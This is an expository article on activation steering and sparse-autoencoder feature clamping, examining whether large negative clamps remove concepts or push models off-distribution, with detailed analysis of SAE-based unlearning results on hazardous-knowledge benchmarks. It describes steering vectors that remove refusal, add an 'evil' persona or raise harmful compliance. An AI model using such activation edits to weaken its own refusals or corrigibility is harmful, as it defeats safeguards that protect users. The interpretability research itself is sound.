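# Off-distribution activations and what steering experiments can show

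## Steering, sparse features and removal by a negative coefficient

Activation steering methods change a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the values it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, use these methods mainly as causal tests. They find an internal pattern that seems to represent a concept (a bridge, a bug in code, evolutionary biology), strengthen or weaken it, and examine the text the model produces. If removing the biology pattern makes the model worse at biology, the model was presumably using that pattern.

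The inference assumes that the edit removed the pattern and changed little else. Many edits change more, and can produce an off-distribution activation, which is an internal state far from those that ordinary text produces, or a combination of values that ordinary text never produces together. The model still produces output from such a state, but that output may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. This is a particular concern with one common method of removing a concept, which sets the concept's strength to a large negative number instead of zero.

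### Activations and steering

Most current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one token position. Steering experiments usually edit the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer adds its output to this vector and later layers take their input from it, so a change at one layer can affect all the layers after it.

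Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, write the basic edit as

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ a fixed direction and $\alpha$ a number that sets the strength. The usual way to get $v$ is to run the model on texts that show some behaviour and texts that do not, average the activations of each group, and subtract. One well-known product of this method is the refusal vector, which researchers add or remove to make a model decline more or fewer requests. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats such results as evidence of causality that need not reveal the whole mechanism behind refusal.

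The strength $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without knowing how long the steering vector is relative to the activation it is added to. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compared models of different sizes in the Qwen3 family and found that the length of an unscaled steering vector ranged from 12 to 27 per cent of the length of the residual stream, with no clear dependence on model size. An apparent trend in how well larger models steer turned out to depend on this variation. When the experimenters scaled the vector to the length of the activation, its effect rose with strength, peaked at low to intermediate values, and then fell as the model's output degraded.

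A difference of averages also picks up everything that differs between the two sets of texts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a "happiness" vector that made a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Researchers who want to edit one concept at a time therefore need a finer set of directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, each with a non-negative coefficient. Its first half, the encoder, computes a coefficient for every direction in its dictionary:

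$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + a_i).$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned encoder direction, $a_i$ is a learned bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each coefficient $f_i$ by a decoder direction $d_i$ and adds up the results. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large coefficients, which leaves most coefficients at zero for any one token. Interpretability researchers call each dictionary entry a feature, and $f_i$ is its feature coefficient.

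Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. Many had a recognisable subject: one responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, another to errors in program code. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, so as much as a third could be missing. Writing $e$ for the missing part and $b$ for a constant vector that the decoder always adds, the full decomposition is

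$$h = b + \sum_i f_i d_i + e, \qquad f_i \ge 0.$$

The equation is exact because $e$ is defined as whatever the other terms leave out. Templeton and colleagues also give every $d_i$ length one, so the coefficient alone determines each term's size. The arithmetic below follows this convention.

A feature's label describes the text that activates it, which may differ from the feature's effect on the output. Chalnev and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with a feature that is active on month names, and the model produced the digits of years. They found that the feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year is a sensible continuation. Removing the feature should therefore disrupt the model's predictions of years more than its predictions of months.

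### What a clamp does to the activation

To edit a feature, Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the error $e$, replace one coefficient with a chosen value, put the pieces back together with $e$ untouched, and let the rest of the model run. They call this clamping. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) still uses the same procedure. If $k$ is the chosen value for feature $j$, then

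$$h' = b + k\,d_j + \sum_{i \ne j} f_i d_i + e = h + (k - f_j)\,d_j.$$

Everything except feature $j$ cancels, and the activation slides along a single line. Setting $k = 0$ is zero ablation, which gives $h' = h - f d$ (dropping the subscript). Setting $k$ to a fixed negative number $-c$ is a negative clamp:

$$h' = h - (f + c)\,d.$$

The feature contributes $f d$, and the extra $c\,d$ corresponds to nothing in the SAE's decomposition of the activation.

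*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) provides realistic numbers. One feature in its experiments, active on text about natural selection and mutation, reached a coefficient of 10.88 on a set of hazardous-biology questions and only 2.6 on ordinary web text. Farrell, Lau and Conmy clamped it to several values, including $-20$. If $d$ has length one, the activation moves as follows.

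| Coefficient before the edit | Distance moved by zero ablation | Distance moved by a clamp to −20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.88 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 2.8 |
| 2.6 | 2.6 | 22.6 | 8.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 20.1 | 201 |

The clamp moves the activation $1 + c/f$ times as far as removing the feature would, so the ratio grows as the feature gets weaker. When the feature's activation is 10.88, removal accounts for about a third of the movement, and at 0.1 it accounts for almost none. Farrell and colleagues applied the clamp only where the feature was active, so the push jumps from 0 to 20 once the feature is even slightly active. Templeton and colleagues clamped at every token position, so tokens without the feature also received the extra push, though there was nothing to remove.

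They also measured their clamps in multiples of the largest coefficient seen in the SAE's training data. If a feature is already at that maximum on a token, clamping it to $-5$ times the maximum shifts the activation by six times the feature's contribution. Clamps typically had to go outside the observed range to have useful effects, and they usually worked between $-10$ and $10$ times the maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model tended to repeat one token indefinitely.

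*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, distinguishes clamping from adding a multiple of the decoder direction. Addition moves every token's activation by the same distance, whereas a clamp moves each one by whatever distance brings the coefficient to its target. The word "steering" covers both a clamp to $-20$ and much smaller changes. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), for example, uses steps of a quarter of a standard deviation of the feature's own variation, which keeps the model close to where it already was.

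### A negative coefficient is not the same as a negative projection

An encoder that ends in a ReLU cannot output a coefficient below zero. It is easy to slide from there to the claim that ordinary activations never lie on the negative side of a feature's direction, and that claim is false. The position of an activation along $d_j$ is its projection, the dot product $d_j \cdot h$. Putting the decomposition into it gives

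$$d_j \cdot h = d_j \cdot b + f_j + \sum_{i \ne j} f_i\,(d_i \cdot d_j) + d_j \cdot e.$$

Only the second term has to be non-negative. An SAE has far more features than the activation has dimensions, so its directions cannot all be perpendicular, and some point partly against others. If $f_j$ is zero and another feature, whose direction has a cosine of $-0.8$ with $d_j$, is active at 10, that feature contributes $-8$ to the projection. The constant and the error can lower the projection further.

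Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that activations from random prompts in Gemma 2 2B have, on average, a large negative projection onto the encoder direction $w$ of feature 4888. The encoder's bias of 86.20 offsets this projection, so the input to the activation function is near zero. A large negative projection can therefore be normal for the network. The decoder direction $d$ need not coincide with $w$, but the equation above also allows large negative projections onto $d$.

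Ordinary activations can also have a negative projection onto a feature's direction, so a negative projection does not prove that a clamped activation is abnormal. The clamped activation may still be abnormal, however. In ordinary activations, the projection is negative because another feature is active or because a component common to all inputs is present. A negative clamp makes the projection more negative without changing any other term. Determining whether the result is far from normal activations requires measuring the distance, not just checking the sign of the coefficient.

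Mayne and colleagues examined the related problem of using an SAE to identify the concepts in a steering vector. They tested a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, and found that the SAE's output was mostly an artefact. Four of the five strongest features were also among the five strongest for an all-zero vector. A steering vector has a much smaller norm than an activation, so the encoder's biases dominate the result. Scaling up the vector does not help, because the biases are there to offset components common to all inputs, and subtracting one set of activations from another has already cancelled those components.

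Their second finding is that the SAE misrepresents the parts of a steering vector that push against features. Of the features active on the contrasting prompts, 51.2 per cent were stronger on the negative ones, so a large part of the steering vector should consist of such pushes. Across seven behaviours, between 44 and 58 of the hundred features that differed most were stronger on the negative prompts. The SAE gives every push against a feature a coefficient of zero, and it can also represent the push as a positive coefficient on a different feature. For example, the steering vector pushed against feature 14004, which was active on the negative prompts. The SAE gave a positive coefficient to feature 3517, which was rarely active on either kind of prompt but has a cosine of $-0.82$ to feature 14004.

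The same geometry applies in reverse to a negative clamp. If some direction had a cosine of $-0.82$ with $d$, a push of 30.88 against $d$ would also be a push of about 25 along that other direction. A researcher who means to remove one feature may therefore be inserting another. Mayne and colleagues suggest that the right description could depend on the activation being pushed, in which case the same edit could remove one feature on one token and insert another on the next.

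Later work has tried several approaches to the decomposition problem. Mayne and colleagues proposed running the SAE on each prompt's activations first and then subtracting the coefficients, so that every input is an ordinary activation and the differences can be negative. Hiramatsu and colleagues trained a very small SAE, with 16 features and no decoder bias, directly on differences between activations. In seven of eight settings, its directions had more consistent effects across prompts than the plain mean difference did, though part of the gain came from filtering out poor candidates. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses no SAE and instead traces which connections in the model a refusal vector acts through. About a tenth of them were enough to account for the vector's effect.

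*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) drops the rule that SAE coefficients must be non-negative. Its SAE keeps the coefficients of largest magnitude whatever their sign, and the paper shows one feature that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". In this kind of SAE, a negative coefficient is an ordinary output that represents the opposite concept, while zero represents absence. An SAE with the usual rule needs two features for the same axis, pointing in roughly opposite directions, and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that most widely used SAEs still impose the rule. Clamping the "man" feature of such a pair to a negative value would come close to activating the "woman" feature. The resulting activation might be entirely normal, but it would still misrepresent a model without the "man" feature.

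How often this happens is unclear. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) steered several models with combinations of feature directions and found that purely negative coefficients mostly left the previously active features in place. In the Gemma models, this fits the view that meaning lies mainly on the positive side of a direction, but the steering results differed qualitatively between models.

### The case for going below zero

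The SAE itself outputs zero when a feature is absent, but setting a feature to zero removes only what the SAE captured in it. Any part of the concept in $e$ or in neighbouring features still reaches the later layers unchanged. People use a negative value because it might cancel that remaining part.

There is good evidence that SAEs lose some of the information in the activations they reconstruct. Templeton and colleagues report that their SAEs suffer from shrinkage, in which the penalty on large coefficients makes the non-zero ones systematically too small. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a similar effect mathematically and finds that features which share their dimensions with many others shrink most, some of them to zero. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) hypothesises that much of the error term consists of features the SAE never learned. When Farrell and colleagues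 replaced the activations of Gemma 2 2B with an SAE's reconstructions, the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by 0.86.

The argument is clearest for shrinkage. In the idealised encoder that Zhu and colleagues derive from the usual penalty, every coefficient is too small by the same amount $\lambda$, and anything below $\lambda$ becomes zero. Zero ablation therefore leaves $\lambda d$ behind on every active token. A fixed clamp to $-\lambda$ is the right correction in this case because it removes exactly that remainder.

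A clamp to $-20$ is right only if the SAE misses 20 units of a feature whose recorded maximum is 10.88. Tokens carrying as much as 19 units of the concept would then have a coefficient of zero, so a clamp that acts only on active tokens would skip them. This is conceivable, but it would make the feature a very poor measure of the concept. If the shortfall is closer to 2, a clamp to $-2$ cancels it and a clamp to $-20$ overshoots by 18.

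Templeton and colleagues suspect they needed large values for a different reason. A feature is typically active together with several others of related meaning, and they were changing only one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same pattern, with broad concepts split over many narrow features and many decoder directions nearly parallel. A push along $d$ can only partly offset these related features. Suppose one of them is active at 8 and its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.5 with $d$. Its contribution has a component of 4 along $d$, which a clamp to $-4$ would cancel, and a component of about 6.9 perpendicular to $d$, which clamping the feature with direction $d$ cannot change.

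The direction $d$ may also represent the concept poorly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of those features; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth recovered nearly all of them in the simplest setting and 43 per cent in a harder one. If $d$ is only loosely related to the concept, zero ablation will do little, as defenders of negative values say, but pushing harder along $d$ will mostly move the activation in a way unrelated to the concept.

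The cancellation argument therefore supports a negative coefficient only up to the point where it cancels what remains of the feature. If an effect appears only when the coefficient is far more negative than any plausible remainder would require, cancellation is a weak explanation for it.

Templeton and colleagues' code-error feature shows how hard it can be to interpret the effect of a negative coefficient. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short Python session in which a misspelt variable name should cause an error, and clamped the feature to $-5$ times its maximum. The model predicted the output that correct code would have given, as it might if it had not detected the bug. When they added another Python input prompt at the end of the text, it rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. A model with no representation of the error might do the same, because it would reproduce the function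 as if the spelling had been correct all along. Alternatively, the large negative value may have acted as a different signal, something closer to "this code is right", which the model never receives from ordinary text. The output alone can't distinguish these explanations, so it doesn't establish whether the model would behave the same way without the feature.

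## What negative clamping did in unlearning experiments

Machine unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities alone. In principle, a developer could do this by finding the SAE features for a dangerous subject and switching them off. When Farrell and colleagues tried this with hazardous biology, setting a feature to zero had no noticeable effect. The model stopped answering correctly only when they clamped features to negative values, and they concluded that negative values are necessary. Later methods clamped features to much more negative values, often −300 or −500.

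### How the experiment measured forgetting

Farrell and colleagues tested two small instruction-tuned models from Google, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. This part has 1,273 four-option questions. Gemma-2b-it answers 44 per cent of them correctly, but guessing would give about 25 per cent, so many of its correct answers could be luck. They therefore tested each question with its options in all 24 orders and kept only the questions that the model got right every time. This left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it.

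This filter removes lucky guesses, but a model that follows a reliable cue in the wording will still pass it. The longest option is correct in 42 per cent of the biology questions. On 39 of the 172 questions, gemma-2b-it chose the right option in all 24 orders even when the prompt left out the question itself. An edit that disrupts the model's use of such cues would lower the score on those 39 questions without removing any knowledge of biology.

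They measured side effects in two ways. The first was accuracy on unrelated questions about US history, geography, computer science and human ageing from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. They filtered these questions in the same way, which left 97 for gemma-2b-it and 300 for gemma-2-2b-it. The second was the increase in the model's loss over 50,000 tokens of ordinary web text. Neither measure covers much harmless biology, so damage to knowledge close to the target could go unnoticed.

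### One feature on one question

The most detailed result is for feature 9163, the natural-selection feature whose coefficient reached 10.88 on the WMDP questions. It comes from the ninth of gemma-2b-it's 18 layers. Farrell and colleagues picked a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answers correctly with option A, and clamped the feature to values from 0 down to −200 wherever it was active.

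At a clamp value of 0, the probability of A stayed above 0.99, and it hardly changed down to −5. Between about −10 and −15 it began to fall, while the probability of C, a wrong answer, rose in proportion. Around −18 to −20, the model gave C a probability above 0.99. At more negative values, the four probabilities stayed roughly constant, while the added loss on web text grew by several orders of magnitude but remained very low in absolute terms. Accuracy on the unrelated questions did not drop at any clamp value down to −30.

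Clamping the feature to zero may have left the answer unchanged because the SAE missed part of the concept, and that part was enough to preserve the answer. The missing part would have to be large, because the answer starts to change only near −10, about as far below zero as the feature's recorded maximum is above it. Alternatively, the model may not need the concept to answer this question. In that case, the negative clamp can't be working by removing the concept, because removing it at zero had already made no difference.

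The model's high confidence in the wrong answer is also hard to explain by lost knowledge. A model that had lost the biology should give each option a probability near 0.25, or perhaps favour the longest one. It would have no obvious reason to give option C a probability of 0.99. Farrell and colleagues raise this issue. They distinguish an edit that destroys the information, after which the answers should vary with the order of the options, from one that replaces it with different information, after which the model should be consistently wrong. They leave open which of the two they had produced.

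They did not test a third possibility, that the push garbles the correct answer and the model chooses the best of the remaining three. On this question, feature 9163 is active mainly on the words of option A, the correct answer, so the push mostly affects that option. The model may then choose a wrong answer, and could do so confidently, with its knowledge of evolution intact.

The clamp changed the model's answer in 19 of the 24 orders of the answer options, so the model was still right in five. Guessing would give about six correct answers, and the paper counts six or fewer as perfect unlearning. But in the order examined closely, the model was almost certain of a wrong answer, and a count of correct answers cannot distinguish that from ignorance. It would help to know whether the model kept choosing the same text or the same letter as the options moved. The number of changed orders also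 varied widely between features and questions, from 2 to 24.

The small rise in loss also calls for some caution, because feature 9163 is inactive on most web text. The average over 50,000 tokens therefore includes many that the clamp never directly affected. A low average is good news for users of the model, but it mostly shows that the clamp seldom applies. It does not measure how badly the clamp disturbs the model on the tokens where it does apply.

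Farrell and colleagues also clamped other, randomly chosen features that were active on the same prompt. Some changed no answers, and others changed answers but had many side effects. Only the biology features produced substantial forgetting with few side effects. This makes it unlikely that just any strong perturbation on this prompt would have given the same result, but it doesn't show how the biology features' directions affect the later layers.

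### Replacing the direction with a random one

The clamp may work because of where the encoder applies it or because of the direction in which it pushes the model's internal state. Farrell and colleagues suspected that the encoder might be detecting hazardous text and the large added vector merely pushing the state out of distribution, in which case any large vector would work.

To test this, they kept the original encoder but changed the direction. Whenever a selected biology feature was active, they clamped a randomly chosen feature to a large negative value instead. In gemma-2-2b-it, the model forgot substantially less and its loss on web text was higher, so the particular directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, the random directions worked as well as the original ones.

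The conflict is difficult to resolve because the two runs differ in more than the model. The gemma-2-2b-it run used a public SAE at layer 3 and features that were often active on hazardous text and rarely active on ordinary text. The gemma-2b-it run used the team's own SAE at layer 9. The team estimated each feature's influence on the correct answer, checked whether clamping it to around −20 changed that answer, and discarded features whose clamping harmed answers to unrelated questions. This selection plausibly favours good detectors, and with a good enough detector a random push may be enough, but I don't claim that this explains the conflict.

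Even in gemma-2-2b-it, the control shows only that the biology directions have more effect than random ones. This might be because later layers are sensitive to those directions, rather than because clamping removes what the model knows. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this kind of comparison more systematic by including two controls at each layer it examines, one built from 64 random SAE features and the other from 64 directions drawn evenly from the whole activation space. Only the first control keeps whatever is special about SAE directions in general.

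### The comparison with fine-tuning

The established alternative was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's weights so that hazardous text produces activations with a different direction and size, while activations on ordinary text stay close to their original values. In gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues compared RMU with clamps on 10, 20 and 50 features, at values from −1 to −100. Both methods could reach similar levels of forgetting. The clamps hurt performance on the unrelated questions more than RMU did, but added less loss on web text. Clamping 10 features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50.

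RMU also produced a model that guesses unevenly. After RMU, gemma-2b-it answered "A" on 62 per cent of the questions, up from 25 per cent. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAE training or the method of intervention would have to change a great deal before SAE-based unlearning could succeed.

### Larger clamps behind a gate

The work that followed mostly changed when the clamp applies. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tested two versions on gemma-2-2b in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*. "Clamp Prime" resembles the original method but clamps a feature only when its activation exceeds a threshold slightly above zero, which should reduce false alarms. "Refusal Clamp" uses ten hazardous-biology features only as a trigger. If any of them exceeds 0.05, the method clamps one other feature, whose label relates to refusal, to −500.

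Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, decided whether to clamp for each whole text instead of for each token. Their method, dynamic guardrails, measures the share of a text's tokens on which at least one of 20 selected features is active. If that share is higher than on 95 per cent of ordinary texts, the method clamps all 20 features to −500 at every token, including tokens where they were inactive. Otherwise it clamps none of them.

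*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that adds −200 or −500 times the direction of a cybersecurity feature to the activation. This is addition rather than clamping, and the formula has no condition for when to apply it.

| Edit | Where it applies | Hazardous questions correct (%) | General questions correct (%) |
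|---|---|---|---|
| Original clamp, 5 features to −200, as run by Muhamed and colleagues | Tokens where the feature is active | 100 → 59.22 | 100 → 99.03 |
| Clamp Prime, 5 features to −300, Khoriaty and colleagues | Tokens where the feature is slightly above zero | 58.60 → 29.85 | 57.10 → 55.17 |
| Refusal Clamp, 1 feature to −500, Khoriaty and colleagues | Where any of 10 other features exceeds 0.05 | 58.60 → 27.18 | 57.10 → 53.52 |
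| Dynamic guardrails, 20 features to −500, Muhamed and colleagues | Every token of a flagged text | 100 → 29.64 | 100 → 99.34 |
| −500 times one direction, Wang and colleagues | No condition | 37.59 → 27.13 | 56.83 → 25.07 |

The starting values differ because Muhamed and colleagues kept only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the answer choices. The last row concerns cybersecurity and the others biology. For each method, they report the setting that produces the most forgetting while keeping at least 99 per cent of the original MMLU accuracy, so the original clamp could produce more forgetting than the table shows if a larger loss of MMLU accuracy were allowed.

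RMU's results varied widely between the two studies. In Khoriaty and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 31.50 per cent with no loss on the general ones. By comparison, their own two methods seem to sacrifice retention for only modest forgetting. In Muhamed and colleagues' experiments, RMU lowered accuracy only to 50.00 per cent on biology and 88.00 per cent on cybersecurity, where their guardrails reached 26.74 per cent. They suggest that the small cybersecurity training set limited RMU's performance.

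With the unconditional edit at −500, accuracy on both sets of questions is close to 25 per cent, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, falls from 43.75 per cent to zero. The model has stopped working in general, and the lost cybersecurity answers are one symptom. Dynamic guardrails push just as hard along 20 directions, at the same layer of the same model, but the MMLU score hardly changes. The gate probably explains this, since it stays closed on most MMLU questions and the model then runs unedited. The retention score therefore mainly reflects how seldom the gate opens by mistake.

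The Refusal Clamp result is the hardest of these to describe as removing knowledge. The method reads the biology features but doesn't edit them. Instead, it clamps a feature associated with refusal to a negative value, which should make the model more willing to answer if the feature's label is right. Accuracy still fell almost to chance. When Khoriaty and colleagues then searched for a string of text that would draw out the forgotten answer, the model kept producing gibberish, as did the RMU model. Ignorance alone would not cause gibberish, so this output is a sign of disruption.

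The strength of the clamp also mattered surprisingly little. With dynamic guardrails, a clamp of −25 was enough to bring accuracy on the hazardous questions close to its lowest level, and results were stable from −100 to −500. This plateau looks more like the effect of an edit that has already overwhelmed whatever else was in the activation than of one that cancels a leftover part of the concept.

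Muhamed and colleagues give a mathematical argument for their choice of features, but it covers a much smaller edit. They assume that the model's output moves in a straight line as feature $j$ goes from its observed coefficient $f_j$ to zero. The expected effect of zero ablation, measured as the divergence between the output distributions with and without the feature, is then

$$\frac{\lVert u_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2],$$

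where $u_j$ is how far the output moves per unit of the feature and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the output. This justifies looking for features with large squared coefficients on hazardous text. For a clamp to $-c$ they note that $(f_j + c)^2$ takes the place of $f_j^2$, provided the straight line continues below zero.

With $c = 500$, the formula gives $510^2$ for a token where the feature has a coefficient of 10 and $500^2$ for a token where it is absent, a difference of 4 per cent. With zero ablation, the same two tokens give 100 and 0. The predicted effect of clamping to −500 therefore depends almost entirely on the size of the clamp and the model's sensitivity to the direction, rather than on whether the concept was present. The argument supports using these features to recognise hazardous text, but it gives little reason to think that the clamp removes what they represent.

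Recognition seems to work well. On MUSE, a benchmark where the texts to forget and the texts to keep are closely related, Muhamed and colleagues again clamped 20 features to −500. The model's score on questions about the news articles to be forgotten fell from 29.51 to 0.44, while its score on the retained articles fell from 26.78 to 25.65.

### Methods that do not go below zero

Farrell and colleagues cite only the experiment with feature 9163 as evidence that clamping to zero is ineffective. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, kept feature coefficients at or above zero and did find an effect. They trained models on facts about invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then suppressed the 50 to 500 features most specific to one author. The most specific feature kept about 2 per cent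 of its coefficient, and the least specific of the selected features kept all of it.

The unlearning experiments compared the rise in loss on the author to be forgotten with the rise on the authors to be kept. With the largest SAEs, of about 64,000 features, the ratio of the first to the second was 6.06 for Llama 3.2 1B and 5.52 for GPT-2 Large. With SAEs of about 4,000 features, it was 3.08 and 1.08. Larger SAEs brought no improvement in GPT-2 Small. The ratio does not measure whether the model stopped giving correct answers. Also, because the method replaces the whole activation with the SAE's reconstruction, some of the added loss on both the forgotten and the kept authors comes from reconstruction error. Still, suppressing many features in a large SAE evidently had an effect that zeroing one feature did not.

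In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model's weights instead of clamping features while it runs. The training makes selected features less active on hazardous text and keeps activations on harmless text from the same field close to the original. Feature activations cannot fall below zero, so the training does not push a feature down further once it is inactive. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 55.26 to 29.67 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary high-school and college biology, which the earlier side-effect tests mostly left out, fell only from 55.27 to 54.45 per cent, compared with 48.77 per cent after RMU. Results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where hazardous accuracy fell from 68.29 to 30.93 per cent and ordinary biology from 76.81 to 74.13, though the model's writing on related topics became noticeably less fluent.

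This is good evidence that forgetting scores near chance do not require large negative coefficients. It does not show that zero ablation works, because fine-tuning can change much more than the selected features. Wang and colleagues' main method also uses fine-tuning, but it deliberately pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random combination of unrelated feature directions. Accuracy fell to 23.91 per cent on the cybersecurity questions and was 55.55 per cent on MMLU.

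*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) cites SAeUron, a 2025 method by Cywiński and Deja, as an example of removing concepts from image diffusion models by ablating SAE features. The paper's own method, ARIA, works on language models. It trains a simple classifier on SAE features to recognise when the model is producing text on a forbidden subject, and then replaces the reply with "I don't know" without editing the features.

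ARIA scored 0.00 per cent on the WMDP cybersecurity questions in both models that Li and colleagues tested, while MMLU fell by 0.50 and 1.36 percentage points. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right, so the zero reflects ARIA's fixed reply. The method changes neither weights nor activations, which leaves all of the model's knowledge in place. A good detector combined with anything that blocks the answer is enough for an excellent result on this kind of benchmark, so the excellent results of gated clamps are weak evidence of removal.

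TOFU includes a stricter measure, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the model's outputs with those of a model that never saw the facts in question. A value near 100 per cent means the test finds no difference. Li and colleagues report 0.01 per cent for ARIA on Gemma 3 1B and between 1.38 and 3.66 per cent for four fine-tuning methods, including RMU, so none of the five came close to behaving like a model that had never learned the facts.

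## Measuring how far an edited activation lies from normal ones

Accuracy scores do not show whether a clamp to −20 or −500 leaves a model in a roughly normal internal state. Examining the activations is a more direct check, but an edited activation can be "normal" in at least three senses. First, some prompt might produce exactly that activation. Second, it might be close to activations that prompts do produce. Third, it might fit its particular point in the text, which an activation that is ordinary elsewhere may not. "Off-manifold" can mean that an activation is abnormal in any of these senses, and each requires different evidence.

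### Whether some prompt produces the same activation

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt can. The function from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning it never reaches some points in the activation space. "Almost always" means that if a developer draws a model's starting weights at random and trains the model in the usual way, the probability that a steered activation exactly matches one produced by a prompt is zero.

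The proof extends one in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which showed that two different prompts almost never share an activation. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their activations is a function of the model's weights. In a transformer with smooth nonlinearities, this function is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its Taylor series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights have zero probability of being in a set with no volume, and gradient descent does not move them into it.

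Mishra and colleagues put a steering vector $v$ into the comparison:

$$g(\theta, v) = \lVert r' - (r + v) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $r'$ is an activation from an ordinary run on one prompt, and $r$ is the activation in the steered run on another prompt just before $v$ is added. At $v = 0$, $g$ is the function from the earlier proof, so $g$ is not zero everywhere, and for a random $v$, $r + v$ almost surely differs from $r'$. This result for one pair of prompts extends to all prompts because each prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so we can number the prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. If sets can be numbered this way and each has zero volume, their union also has zero volume. A random $v$ therefore almost surely makes $r + v$ differ from $r'$ for all prompts at once.

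Steering vectors used in practice are usually differences of averages rather than random vectors. Such a vector comes from the same weights as the activations, so it might conceivably line up with the differences between activations. Another theorem rules this out, provided that the prompts behind the averages vary in length and wording. The last theorem covers a vector chosen to turn one prompt's activation into another's. Such a vector always exists for a single token position, but it almost surely fails at the next position.

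These theorems all assume that the experimenter adds the same vector at every position. They do not strictly cover clamps, because a clamp moves each token by a different distance, and Farrell and colleagues' version leaves many tokens unchanged. However, the counting argument supports a similar conclusion for clamps.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts in three small chat models, one each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 families. They used SipIt, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that reconstructs a prompt from its activations. SipIt tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and repeats the search at the next position. They tested ten prompts with each of two steering vectors. In one experiment they subtracted a refusal direction, which pushes against something the model represents,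 as a negative clamp does. In the other they added a vector for an "evil" persona.

With unedited activations, SipIt recovered the prompts in all three models. With steered activations, it failed at the first token of every prompt in every model. The experimenters then took the closest token at each position, even though none matched, and in most cases these tokens reproduced the original prompt. When they ran the reconstructed prompt without steering, the model behaved normally. So steering had moved the activations away from their starting points, but not towards those of another prompt of the same length. The starting points were still the nearest ordinary activations that the search found.

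To test whether a longer prompt would do better, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour in front of the question. With enough examples, Llama began to behave as if steered, but its activations were further from the steered ones than they had been with the question alone. Some of the extra distance may come from the long prefix, which changes later activations whatever it contains. Even so, the prompt and the steering vector seem to have produced similar behaviour from different internal states.

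The unreachable points exist because text comes in discrete tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, consider what happens if one can feed a transformer arbitrary vectors in place of token embeddings. A typical layer computes $x + f(N(x))$, where $N$ normalises its input to a bounded size and $f$ is the rest of the layer. Reaching a target $y$ requires an $x$ with

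$$x = y - f(N(x)).$$

The right-hand side is continuous and stays within a fixed distance of $y$, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a solution. The same holds for any stack of such layers. So if the input vectors can be chosen freely, the model can reach any activation, including the result of a clamp to −500.

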